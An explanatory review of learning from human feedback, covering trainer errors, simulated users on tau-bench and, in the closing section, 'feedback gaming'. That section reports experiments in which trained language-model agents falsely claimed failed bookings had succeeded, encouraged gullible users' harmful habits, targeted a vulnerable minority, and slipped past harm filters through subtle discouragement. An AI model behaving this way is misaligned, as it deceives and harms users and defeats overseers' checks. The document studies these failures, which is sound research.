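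Showing people what the agent has learned can help keep them involved. Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested this in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* with 51 people, who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris at home as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. A third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the board position was unlike any that had received feedback.

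| | Game only | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | – | 2.2 times more | 1.3 times more |
| Extra feedback | – | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Both charts led people to train longer and give more feedback, but the group that gave the most feedback ended up with the worst agents. The differences in lines cleared could be due to chance (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart), so the experiment doesn't establish that either chart changed the final result. It does show that the amount of feedback is a poor measure of how well training is going.

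Li, Whiteson and colleagues suspected that people in the third group were pressing keys to bring the uncertainty bar down, even when they had no opinion about the move. To test this, they took the recorded feedback of people who had seen only the game and added random yeses and noes to 25 per cent of the moves that had received no answer. The resulting agents performed about as badly as the third group's and had a similar average uncertainty. This makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers chose the percentage that fitted best, and 50 per cent fitted the later stages of training better.

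People who described themselves as empathetic trained worse agents when they saw the uncertainty chart (r = −0.73). Perhaps they tried hardest to help an agent that looked unsure. But the researchers calculated 24 correlations, so this one may well be a coincidence.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Collecting more answers helps against random errors but not against consistent ones. Suppose two trainers, Anna and Ben, give feedback in the corridor. Anna knows the right direction but presses the wrong key at random one time in five, so she is right 80 per cent of the time. Ben never presses the wrong key, but he mistakenly believes that stepping left from cell 3 is a good move, so he always approves of stepping either left or right from there. He is still right about seven of the eight possible moves (two directions from each of four cells), or 87.5 per cent, which makes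 him more accurate than Anna.

Suppose the agent collects several answers about stepping left from cell 3 and goes with the majority.

| Number of answers | Chance that Anna's majority is wrong | Chance that Ben's majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 100% |

Anna's errors are random, so they largely cancel out. Ben's error is systematic, so more answers only make the agent more certain of it. An agent that learns to predict Ben's feedback will expect a yes for both directions in cell 3. If it steps left there, it has no reason to change, so it will go back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and never reach the goal. Ben is more accurate than Anna overall, but a single mistaken belief can ruin the policy, depending on where it occurs. An agent that searches for approval may also find and exploit such a mistake.

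Random errors still slow learning, as with Advise. To reach the same confidence, an agent that averages answers needs about 13 times as many from a trainer who is right 60 per cent of the time as from one who is right 80 per cent of the time.

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, saw this effect with Deep COACH. A program judged the actions of an agent that had to balance a pole on a cart, and the researchers flipped 40 per cent of the program's answers at random. With unlimited answers, the agent still learned to balance the pole, though slowly. With a limited number, its performance deteriorated and it lost skills it had already acquired. Since people can give only a limited number of answers, their random errors may not cancel out in practice.

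Asking the same question twice can reveal random errors but not systematic ones. If the errors in Yu and colleagues' good-or-bad group had been random and independent, agreement of 76 per cent would mean that each answer was right about 86 per cent of the time. But Ben would give the same wrong answer every time because he holds a mistaken belief. To discover his mistake, the designer needs outside evidence, such as a second trainer who doesn't share the belief or a test of whether the agent reaches the goal.

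### Weighing several trainers

If several people give feedback, the software can estimate how reliable each of them is and weight their answers accordingly. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) extended Advise to do this in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which actions are probably right, given how reliable each trainer seems, and estimating how reliable each trainer is, given which actions are probably right. It starts from what the agent has learned from the task's own reward, so the estimates don't depend only on whether the trainers agree.

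In tests, four simulated trainers were right 90, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the first says yes to an action and the other three say no. A simple vote would reject the action by three to one. If the odds that the action is right start out even, the first trainer's yes multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the noes from the second and third divide them by 4 and 1.5. The fourth trainer is wrong more often than right, so their no counts in favour of the action and multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. The final odds are 3.5 to 1, which is a 78 per cent probability that the action is right.

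To test the estimates, Erskine and colleagues gave agents in a small Pac-Man game a trainer who was right 80, 60, 40 or 20 per cent of the time. Agents that always assumed 80 per cent did poorly when the trainer was less accurate, while agents that estimated the accuracy did well in all four cases. When the trainer was right 80 per cent of the time, the agents that assumed this did best, so a designer who has already measured a trainer's accuracy is better off using that figure than having the agent estimate it.

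After each episode, the algorithm also chooses the actions it is least sure about and requests feedback on them. In a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, an agent decided when to give insulin and how much. The table shows the share of time during training that blood glucose was in the healthy range.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
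|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having feedback at all, and choosing which questions to ask added 5 to 8 percentage points. The choice made hardly any difference in a taxi game with many good routes, where an agent can be unsure between two equally good actions. All the trainers in these tests were programs that made random errors.

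The method gives each trainer a single reliability estimate for all actions. Ben would get a high one because he is right about almost everything, so his mistake in cell 3 would count for more than Anna's correct answers there. If most trainers share a mistake, the algorithm may even lower its reliability estimate for the one who is right. Separate estimates for different kinds of situation could help, but they require more feedback. *RAR^2* (2026), which studies yes-or-no verdicts on language models' answers, shows that one verdict per answer isn't enough to estimate how reliable the verdicts are. It is therefore worth collecting more than one verdict in some cases.

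### Filtering out suspicious answers

With only one trainer, the software can still look for answers that don't fit the rest. Li, Das and Taylor's method adds a small neural network that predicts the feedback for each action. The network first learns from a few dozen answers known to be correct. During training, the software takes a batch of stored answers and ranks them by how badly they fit the network's predictions. If the error rate is known to be 30 per cent, it keeps the 70 per cent that fit best. It also flips some of the answers that fit worst, since a wrong yes should have been a no. Both the agent and the network then learn from the corrected batch.

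When 30 per cent of the answers in the pole-balancing task were wrong, filtering raised the share of correct answers from 70 to about 95 per cent, before the software flipped any answers. The complete method learned well in this task and in two others, a simulated moon landing and a maze with a locked door, while ordinary Deep COACH was unstable or failed. With 40 per cent wrong, the method still beat the alternatives, but it became unstable in the pole task and no longer landed the spacecraft successfully on average.

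These gains depend on conditions that a designer can't assume. The software was given the exact share of wrong answers, and the errors were spread evenly over all actions. Performance began to suffer when 30 per cent of the starting examples were also wrong. The method would probably not help with Ben, because a mistake he makes every time is easy to predict and so looks like a good answer. The filter might catch his first few mistakes if the starting examples happened to include the correct answer for cell 3, but a designer who could identify the critical cases in advance would have little need for the filter.

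### Letting trainers say that they are not sure

An easier remedy is to give trainers a "not sure" button so that they don't have to guess. Suppose a trainer has a clear opinion on 60 per cent of the moves and is right about 95 per cent of those. If the software requires an answer every time, the trainer has to guess on the rest, so overall accuracy falls to 77 per cent and each answer carries about 0.22 bits of information. With the button, the agent gets only 60 answers for every 100 questions, but each answer carries about 0.71 bits, which averages 0.43 bits per question. The agent learns almost twice as much from the same number of questions because it no longer has to treat confident answers as possible guesses.

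This calculation assumes that people know when they are guessing. The closest experimental evidence is a simulation by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, in which random answers about moves that nobody had judged made the agents worse. FRESH let viewers say they couldn't tell, but its tests didn't isolate the effect of that option. A "not sure" button takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including even without better evidence, though it won't help with people like Ben, who are sure of their wrong answers.

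### Answers that only guide exploration

The remedies so far try to clean up the answers before the agent learns from them. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) instead limits what a wrong answer can do. In its method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), human feedback affects only where the agent explores, and the agent learns how to act from its own experience.

People see two states that the agent has reached and choose the one that is closer to the goal. These are comparisons, but a yes or no to whether a state looks promising could serve the same purpose. The software uses the answers to estimate a distance f(s, g) from each visited state s to the goal g, and picks a state to explore from with probability

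P(s) = exp(−αf(s, g)) / Σ exp(−αf(s′, g))

where the sum runs over all visited states s′ and α sets how much the software trusts the estimates. The agent returns to the chosen state and acts at random for a while. Afterwards, the software relabels the run: whatever state the agent reached counts as the goal it had been aiming for, and the actions that led there become examples of how to reach it. A walk from cell 2 to cell 4 teaches the agent how to get from cell 2 to cell 4, whatever the trainer thought of it.

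Suppose the agent has visited cells 1, 2 and 3, which are four, three and two steps from the goal. With accurate estimates and α = 1, it would start from cell 3 about 67 per cent of the time. If a trainer's mistakes lead the software to estimate that cell 2 is one step from the goal, this falls to 26 per cent. Exploration slows down, but the agent still sometimes starts from cell 3, and once it wanders from there into cell 5, it has a correct example of how to reach the goal. Even a systematic error can therefore only delay learning, though in a large task the delay could be very long.

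Torne and colleagues tested the method with 109 people in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 answers about a robot in a simulated kitchen. They could answer at any time, and giving the suggested 30 answers took less than two minutes. The agent, which also started with five demonstrations, learned faster than one whose answers came from a program using a simple distance formula. It also did better than an agent that learned from 1,670 answers from four people, so the variety of judges did no visible harm. In another test, the team added random errors to simulated answers, and the agent needed more steps but still learned the task.

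The method also worked on a real robot arm. The robot learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 human answers over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 answers over six hours, again after five demonstrations. This is far fewer than most of the methods above require, because the robot trains mostly without supervision.

However, the designer has to specify the goal as a state that the software can recognise. This is easy when the goal is to put an object in a certain place, but hard when it is to hold a polite conversation or to keep a robot at a comfortable distance from its co-workers. For such tasks, the trainer's judgement defines what good behaviour is, so the software can't use that judgement only to guide exploration.

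## Software that stands in for the human judge

In many of the experiments above, a program gave the feedback instead of a person. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) explain why in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*. People cost money and take time to recruit. They also differ, so a better result may come from a better trainer instead of a better algorithm. And they can't repeat an experiment from scratch, because they remember the task and get tired of it. Bignold and colleagues ran 3,600 training sessions with simulated trainers, which would hardly have been possible with volunteers.

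### The error-free oracle

The simplest substitute is an oracle, which judges each action using the true reward or the policy of an agent that has already learned the task. It usually gives immediate, error-free feedback on every action. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reviewed 18 papers on robot learning. Thirteen used oracles, and three of those involved no human trainers.

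An oracle only works for a task that somebody has already solved, and such a task doesn't need human feedback. Oracles are therefore useful for comparing algorithms, but they can't teach an agent what a person wants in a new situation. They usually make an algorithm look better than it would with people, but they can also make it look worse, as in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man test, where the oracle rejected good moves that volunteers accepted.

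### Adding faults on purpose

A designer can make an oracle more realistic by giving it human faults, such as late, missing, wrong or overly generous answers. Bignold and colleagues also list partial knowledge of the task and a goal that drifts away from the agent's during training.

They tested accuracy and availability in Mountain Car, with a program in place of the students from their earlier experiment. The program had access to the best policy, and its answers again counted as +1 or −1 in the agent's reward. Accuracy and availability each ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20, which gave 36 trainers.

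If the trainer answers with probability a and is right with probability p, the feedback favours the right action over the wrong one by an average of

2a(2p − 1)

A trainer who is always right but answers only a fifth of the time gives the right action the same average advantage, 0.4, as one who always answers but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Below 50 per cent accuracy, the feedback favours the wrong action. The experiment fits this formula, since performance dropped most when accuracy fell to 40 per cent. A little accurate feedback helped a great deal, and further feedback helped less and less.

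All the errors in this test were random. None of the 36 trainers had a fixed misconception like Ben's in the corridor, so the test doesn't measure how much harm such a misconception would do. Bignold and colleagues also chose the accuracy and availability values rather than measuring them in people.

### Fitting a simulated trainer to a real one

Huang and colleagues describe a trainer's yes-or-no feedback with five numbers. Software can calculate these numbers from a recorded session and use them to modify an oracle.

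| Parameter | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that get an answer |
| Delay | Average time between the start of the latest action and the answer |
| Accuracy | Share of all actions that get the answer a perfect oracle would give |
| Bias | ½ + ½ × (share of actions that get a yes − share of actions that are optimal) |
| Strictness | ½ × (average rank of approved actions + average of 1 − rank for rejected actions) |

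An action's rank runs from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. A trainer who approves 70 per cent of actions when only 50 per cent are optimal has a bias of 0.6, where 0.5 is neutral.

The researchers changed one parameter at a time in a simulated taxi game, using an agent that combined TAMER with ordinary reinforcement learning. Rarer, later or less accurate feedback slowed learning. Trainers who accepted second-best actions did more damage, and the agent couldn't learn the task from the most lenient ones. This makes sense because an agent that gets a yes for two actions can't tell from the feedback which is better. Bias made little difference unless the trainer never said no.

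They then fitted the parameters to 22 people who had spent 20 minutes judging a robot arm as it tried to put a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. The participants also adjusted sliders to make an oracle behave as they thought they had. Their settings for bias matched their recorded behaviour fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.63), but their settings for delay, strictness and accuracy showed no significant match. Seven thought they had almost no delay. Recordings are therefore a better basis for a simulated trainer than people's self-descriptions.

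The strictness measure does not reliably separate strict trainers from lenient or inconsistent ones. If the robot's five possible actions are equally common, a trainer who approves only the best action scores 0.81, and so does one who rejects only the worst. A trainer who answers at random scores 0.5. Most participants scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which Huang and colleagues interpret as leniency, but inconsistent answers could produce the same scores.

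The model also keeps each person's parameters fixed, although one participant reported tolerating failed catches at first and punishing them later. The researchers did not train one agent on a person's feedback and another on the matching simulated trainer, which would be the most direct test of the method.

### From simulated callers to language models

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, started using simulated users in the 1990s. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, explain that recorded conversations could not cover enough situations. One system distinguished about 10⁸⁷ conversation states, while a typical collection held around a thousand conversations. An influential model from 1997 chose the simulated caller's next move using probabilities that depended only on what the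 system had just said. The caller could therefore ask for a flight from New York and then give New York as the destination. Later models gave the caller a fixed goal and a simple memory.

Today the simulated user is usually a language model prompted with a description of what the person wants. The model can write the user's messages, judge the agent's work, or do both, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A model that imitates a user convincingly may still be a poor judge, so each role needs its own test.

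### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested both roles on tau-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a customer and can look up and change records. A program then scores it 1 if the database ends up correct and 0 if not. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people do it, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 language models on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. After each conversation, the customers filled in a survey about the agent.

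The team's User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Each combines several habits, such as how often the user is polite. If a habit has a rate of M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 15.3 per cent of people's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48. Very short messages made up 29 per cent of people's messages but only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7.

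The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (share of tasks at the level) × |success with simulator − success with people|

The score is 100 × (1 − ECE), where ECE is the expected calibration error. Sorting tasks by difficulty matters because errors can otherwise cancel out. Suppose the agent succeeds on 20 per cent of hard tasks and 80 per cent of easy ones with a simulator, but on 30 and 70 per cent with people. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, both averages are 50 per cent, but the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

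To compute the sixth score, the team converts all survey answers to a scale from 0 to 1, takes the average gap between the simulator's ratings and people's, and subtracts it from 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall.

| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Dealing with uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
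| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Much of the gap comes from style, which counts as much as ratings in the index. A designer who needs a judge should look at the ratings score alone. Claude 3 Haiku's index was only 61.8, but its ratings were closer to people's (78.3) than DeepSeek's were.

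The simulators were generally too cooperative. They gave details before the agent asked for them and rarely complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The simulators' ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1, which the team examined more closely, gave higher ratings than people did, by 55 per cent of the scale for human-likeness and 18 per cent for overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

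The automatic check could not replace people's opinions either. The human customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those that passed. The customers may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they could not inspect the database.

Telling the simulator to act more like a person didn't help. When the team told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because some behaviors moved closer to people's while others overshot or got worse.

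The human participants were also acting, since none of them needed a refund or a new flight. A customer with money at stake might be less patient, which would make the true gap larger.

### A better match for some customers than for others

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first measured how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. On the 115 retail tasks in tau-bench, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of nine points could easily reverse a comparison between two agents tested with different simulators.

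They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to complete 18 of the tasks with the same agent. GPT-4o also played the simulated customer. They calculated an ECE much as Zhou and colleagues did, but with six levels of difficulty, each weighted by its number of human conversations. They assigned each task to a level by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs of it.

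The agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with US participants, not far below its 50 per cent with simulated customers, but the ECE was 15.1 points. With people, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent.

The way the levels were set probably exaggerates this pattern. An agent with a true success rate of 30 per cent on a task will fail it five times in a row about one time in six, so the hardest level includes some tasks that the agent failed by chance. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's success over all their simulators.

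| US participants | Agent's success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

Among participants aged 18 to 34, the fit was worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and people in India. The ECE was 18.9 for both groups, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. These groups were small, and with about 27 conversations per level, chance alone would produce an ECE of around 7 points, because the formula counts every deviation as an error. The difference between the two dialects in the table is more convincing because it is based on more people.

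Seshadri and colleagues also tried adjusting the simulator. Asking it to be less polite improved the fit for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for people in India and Kenya, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and people in Nigeria. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city improved the fit for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6, so a single prompt is unlikely to make the simulator fit every group.

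### From a misleading test to a misleading teacher

Neither tau-bench study trained an agent, so any implications for training are inferences. If a simulator makes an agent look too good in a test, the developer only gets an inflated score, but in training the same simulator also shapes the agent's behaviour. An agent whose customers always give their order number at the start has little reason to learn to ask for it, and one that never meets an angry customer gets no practice calming one down.

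A simulator that approves too many attempts could also slow learning. GRPO subtracts the group's average rating from each rating, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets a yes. Suppose people would approve 60 per cent of an agent's attempts and a simulator approves 90 per cent. In a group of eight independent attempts, all eight would get a yes less than 2 per cent of the time from people but 43 per cent of the time from the simulator. Adding the same amount to every numerical rating would not affect learning, because subtracting the average would cancel the increase.

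Some training experiments support the worry about cooperative users. Schatzmann and colleagues describe dialogue systems that learned to ask for the departure city, destination, date, time, airline and seat all at once, because the simulated caller always answered everything. Systems trained with a crude simulator did well with that simulator but failed with better ones, which were also programs.

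In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small chat assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real users had sent to chatbots. In both cases, other language models scored the conversations. For the final test, 283 people compared the assistants.

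The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (±4.2 points), so training brought no measurable benefit to people, although the assistant's scores with its own simulator rose. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1 per cent (±3.8). This is good evidence that the user's side of the conversation matters in training. Separate models did the judging, so the result does not show what happens when the simulator's own approval is the reward.

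### More faithful simulators

Suh and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues, in which the four simulators specially trained to imitate people scored only 47 to 67 on the index. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models were bad at following the detailed instructions of a tau-bench task. Open-ended chat involves fewer such instructions. If that explanation is right, training on human messages helps only as long as the model can still follow detailed instructions about its character's goals.

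*MIMESIS* (2026) tries to provide both. Its simulator is trained on human conversations, then trained to produce 13 patterns of realistic behaviour at suitable moments in a task. Across eight environments, agents trained with this 9-billion-parameter simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, no matter which of nine unfamiliar simulators played the user in the test. The agents therefore probably hadn't just adapted to one simulator, but all nine could be unrealistic in the same ways.

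A larger model does not necessarily make a better simulator for training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared simulators with 20 and 120 billion parameters on 34 retail tasks. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outperformed the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the pattern disappeared. The differences were within the noise, and each agent was trained only once. Suh and colleagues found that a larger model helped if it had been trained on human messages, but not if it was only playing a role.

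The simulator can also supply the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on a reward taken directly from the simulated user outperformed those trained on a separate judge's scores, and training took much less computation. The final test used checklists of what a good answer should contain, so it is still unclear whether people would prefer these assistants. Some more direct evidence supports training with simulated users in general. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that tests with people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a set of simulated users for training agents in tasks such as travel planning.

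### When simulated and human ratings give similar results

Kharyal and colleagues compared human ratings with a program's ratings more directly. Eight people each gave 100 ratings to recorded movements of one or both of two simulated robots, a reaching arm and a hopping leg. The researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings and a new agent on each reward model. They did the same with ratings the program derived from the true reward. The agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse.

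This happened even though people rated differently from the program. They used between 4 and 12 grades, and often gave different grades to movements with nearly the same true reward. The learning method probably helped, because it uses only the order of the grades, so people don't all have to use the scale in the same way. The comparison also favoured the program, because the researchers measured success by the same true reward that had produced its ratings, and an agent would have received no credit for moving in a way people preferred.

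The result comes from too few people to establish that simulated ratings are generally good enough, and a yes or no preserves less of the ranking than a scale with several grades. But it suggests that a simple program can adequately replace the human judge when people's ratings broadly agree with a measurable goal, such as reaching a point or hopping forward. Customer service has no such measure of customer satisfaction, so a simulated judge has to predict people's opinions, and the tau-bench ratings show how far off those predictions can be.

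## Policies that win approval without doing the task

A customer asks a booking assistant for three tickets to a Broadway show. The assistant calls the booking tool, which returns an error because its database is down. The customer sees only the chat, not the error. If the assistant admits that the booking failed, it will probably get a thumbs down. If it replies that the tickets are on their way, it will probably get a thumbs up, and training will make such replies more likely.

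Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*. The agent gets positive feedback by influencing or misleading the judge instead of doing the task well. Here the agent's behaviour causes the judge's mistake, whereas Ben was wrong about cell 3 before the agent took its first step. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before a yes.

### What the customer can't see

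Suppose 90 per cent of customers who believe they have tickets give a thumbs up, compared with 20 per cent of those who are told about the error. Suppose also that a share q of customers discover a false report before they rate the conversation, and that none of them approve. A false report then gets a thumbs up with probability 0.9 × (1 − q), which is higher than the 20 per cent for an honest report unless q is at least about 78 per cent. Most customers would find out only after rating, perhaps when they arrive at the theatre.

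Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse judges who see only part of what happened. Let J be the average true return of a policy and J_obs the average return as the judge perceives it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the judge overrates the policy's episodes and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate them. Now compare the policy that looks best to the judge with the one that really is best. If they differ, the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

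Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating *deceptive inflation*, as in the false report about the tickets. They call it *overjustification* when a policy reduces underrating at the expense of the task. A booking assistant would do this if sending the customer a long commentary on every search left it less time to find good seats. The argument applies even to sensible judges, who can also overrate work they can't see.

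### Four environments

The theory shows which policy is best at winning approval, but training might never produce it. To test this, Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their situations. A second copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in one environment, where GPT-4o-mini did so. The team counted the top sixteenth of each round's conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, because the simulated users were bad at giving such feedback only occasionally.

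| Environment | The user's situation | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the tool fails out of sight | Report a successful booking, discourage the user from booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
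| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that users went ahead much more often |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion in the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained agent praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid detection.

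These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training with KTO, the method for learning from unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They can emerge without any search for clever strategies, because an agent's replies vary by chance and some play down a failed booking slightly more than others. If those replies earn slightly better ratings, they are more likely to end up in the top sixteenth, and the next round starts from an agent that plays down failures a little more often.

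The problem seems to extend beyond one training method or model. Preliminary experiments with a different method, which trained only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results. Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the team spent less effort tuning the training for these models. The behaviour also sometimes spread between tasks. An agent trained only to give advice about risky actions consistently lied about failed bookings too.

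### When only two users in a hundred are open to influence

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the booking assistant, because customers can't see the tool, but many people in a therapy-like conversation would object to a chatbot that encouraged their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who approved of such encouragement, and others, who disapproved. The agent received background notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

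Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This pays because the agent can tell the groups apart. Suppose some cue appears with 90 per cent of gameable users and 1 per cent of the others. The probability that a user with the cue is gameable is then

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.65

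If a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from any other user, it increases approval only when given to users who show the cue for being gameable. A booking assistant could similarly learn to give false reports only to customers who seem unlikely to check them.

The cue an agent uses to identify gameable users can be arbitrary. In one follow-up test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the agent learned to target those who liked red. In another, the opening messages and notes were identical for both groups, so the agent had to work out during the conversation whether a user was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others. But half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so it is less certain that an agent could identify a 2 per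 cent minority from such weak cues.

The researchers also asked a trained agent to write down its reasons before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In one case, it reasoned that a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days needed a small dose to keep his job. When the notes described the same man as open to examining his addiction, it advised him against the drug. Training hadn't used written reasons, so it had changed them only indirectly. The reasons quite often showed a readiness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. It isn't clear how well the written reasons reflect what determines the reply.

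### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues found that continuing the agent's safety training alongside the training on user feedback did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They added examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This probably failed because the examples came from other conversations, so nothing in them contradicted the high ratings for encouraging these particular users.

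The team also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a written set of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a fairly low limit of 2;
- the general instruction again, but with each rejected conversation used as an example of what not to do.

The filters often helped, but none was consistently best. In the booking environment, they stopped the agent from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The agent instead learned to talk customers out of booking, so they never learned that the tool had failed. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

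The filter, GPT-4o-mini, was given the failed tool call and instructions explaining that the user couldn't see it and that hiding errors was deceptive. But a question about the weather is harmless in most conversations, so it is hard to recognise as a way of hiding an error.

A filter also shifts training towards the behaviour it is worst at recognising. Suppose half of the top-rated conversations contain a false report and a tenth contain a subtle discouragement. If the filter catches 95 per cent of the false reports but only 10 per cent of the discouragements, the remaining discouragements outnumber the remaining false reports by more than three to one.

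In the therapy and political environments, the filter did recognise most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much milder. Agents trained on these borderline cases could still become clearly harmful. Mildly harmful examples can apparently be enough to make an agent behave worse than any of them.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained agents standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test adds the user's opinion to a quiz question and measures how much the answers change. In another, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution that the user claims to like or to have written. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

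The scores often barely changed, even for agents trained entirely on gameable users. With 2 per cent gameable users, the therapy agent scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the agent about as harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The tests don't trigger the behaviour because they don't contain failed tool calls or users who resemble the gameable minority. A developer would have to inspect conversations like the ones used in training to find it, which outsiders usually can't do. A language model can catch blatant cases, but it has the same weakness as the filter when the behaviour is subtle. Comparing the assistant's statements with the booking system's records would be a more reliable way to detect false reports.

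### How far simulated users support the conclusion

An obvious objection is that programs, not people, gave all of this feedback. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some settings were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience, which raised their later ratings.

*PRISM-X* (2026) found that chatbots were more sycophantic than the real people they talked to, but that users played by language models were more sycophantic than the chatbots. Such simulated users may also give approval too easily, although the study measured their messages and not their ratings.

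Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. The experiment with 2 per cent gameable users supports this, because it requires only a few people to reward harmful replies. They also argue that testing this kind of training on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

The reply is strongest for the booking assistant, because real customers can't see tool calls either and plausibly prefer good news. A real tool would fail much less often, so an agent would get fewer chances to learn to make false reports, but the incentive would be the same. The action-advice result is weaker evidence because the researchers built the reward for harmful choices into the simulation.

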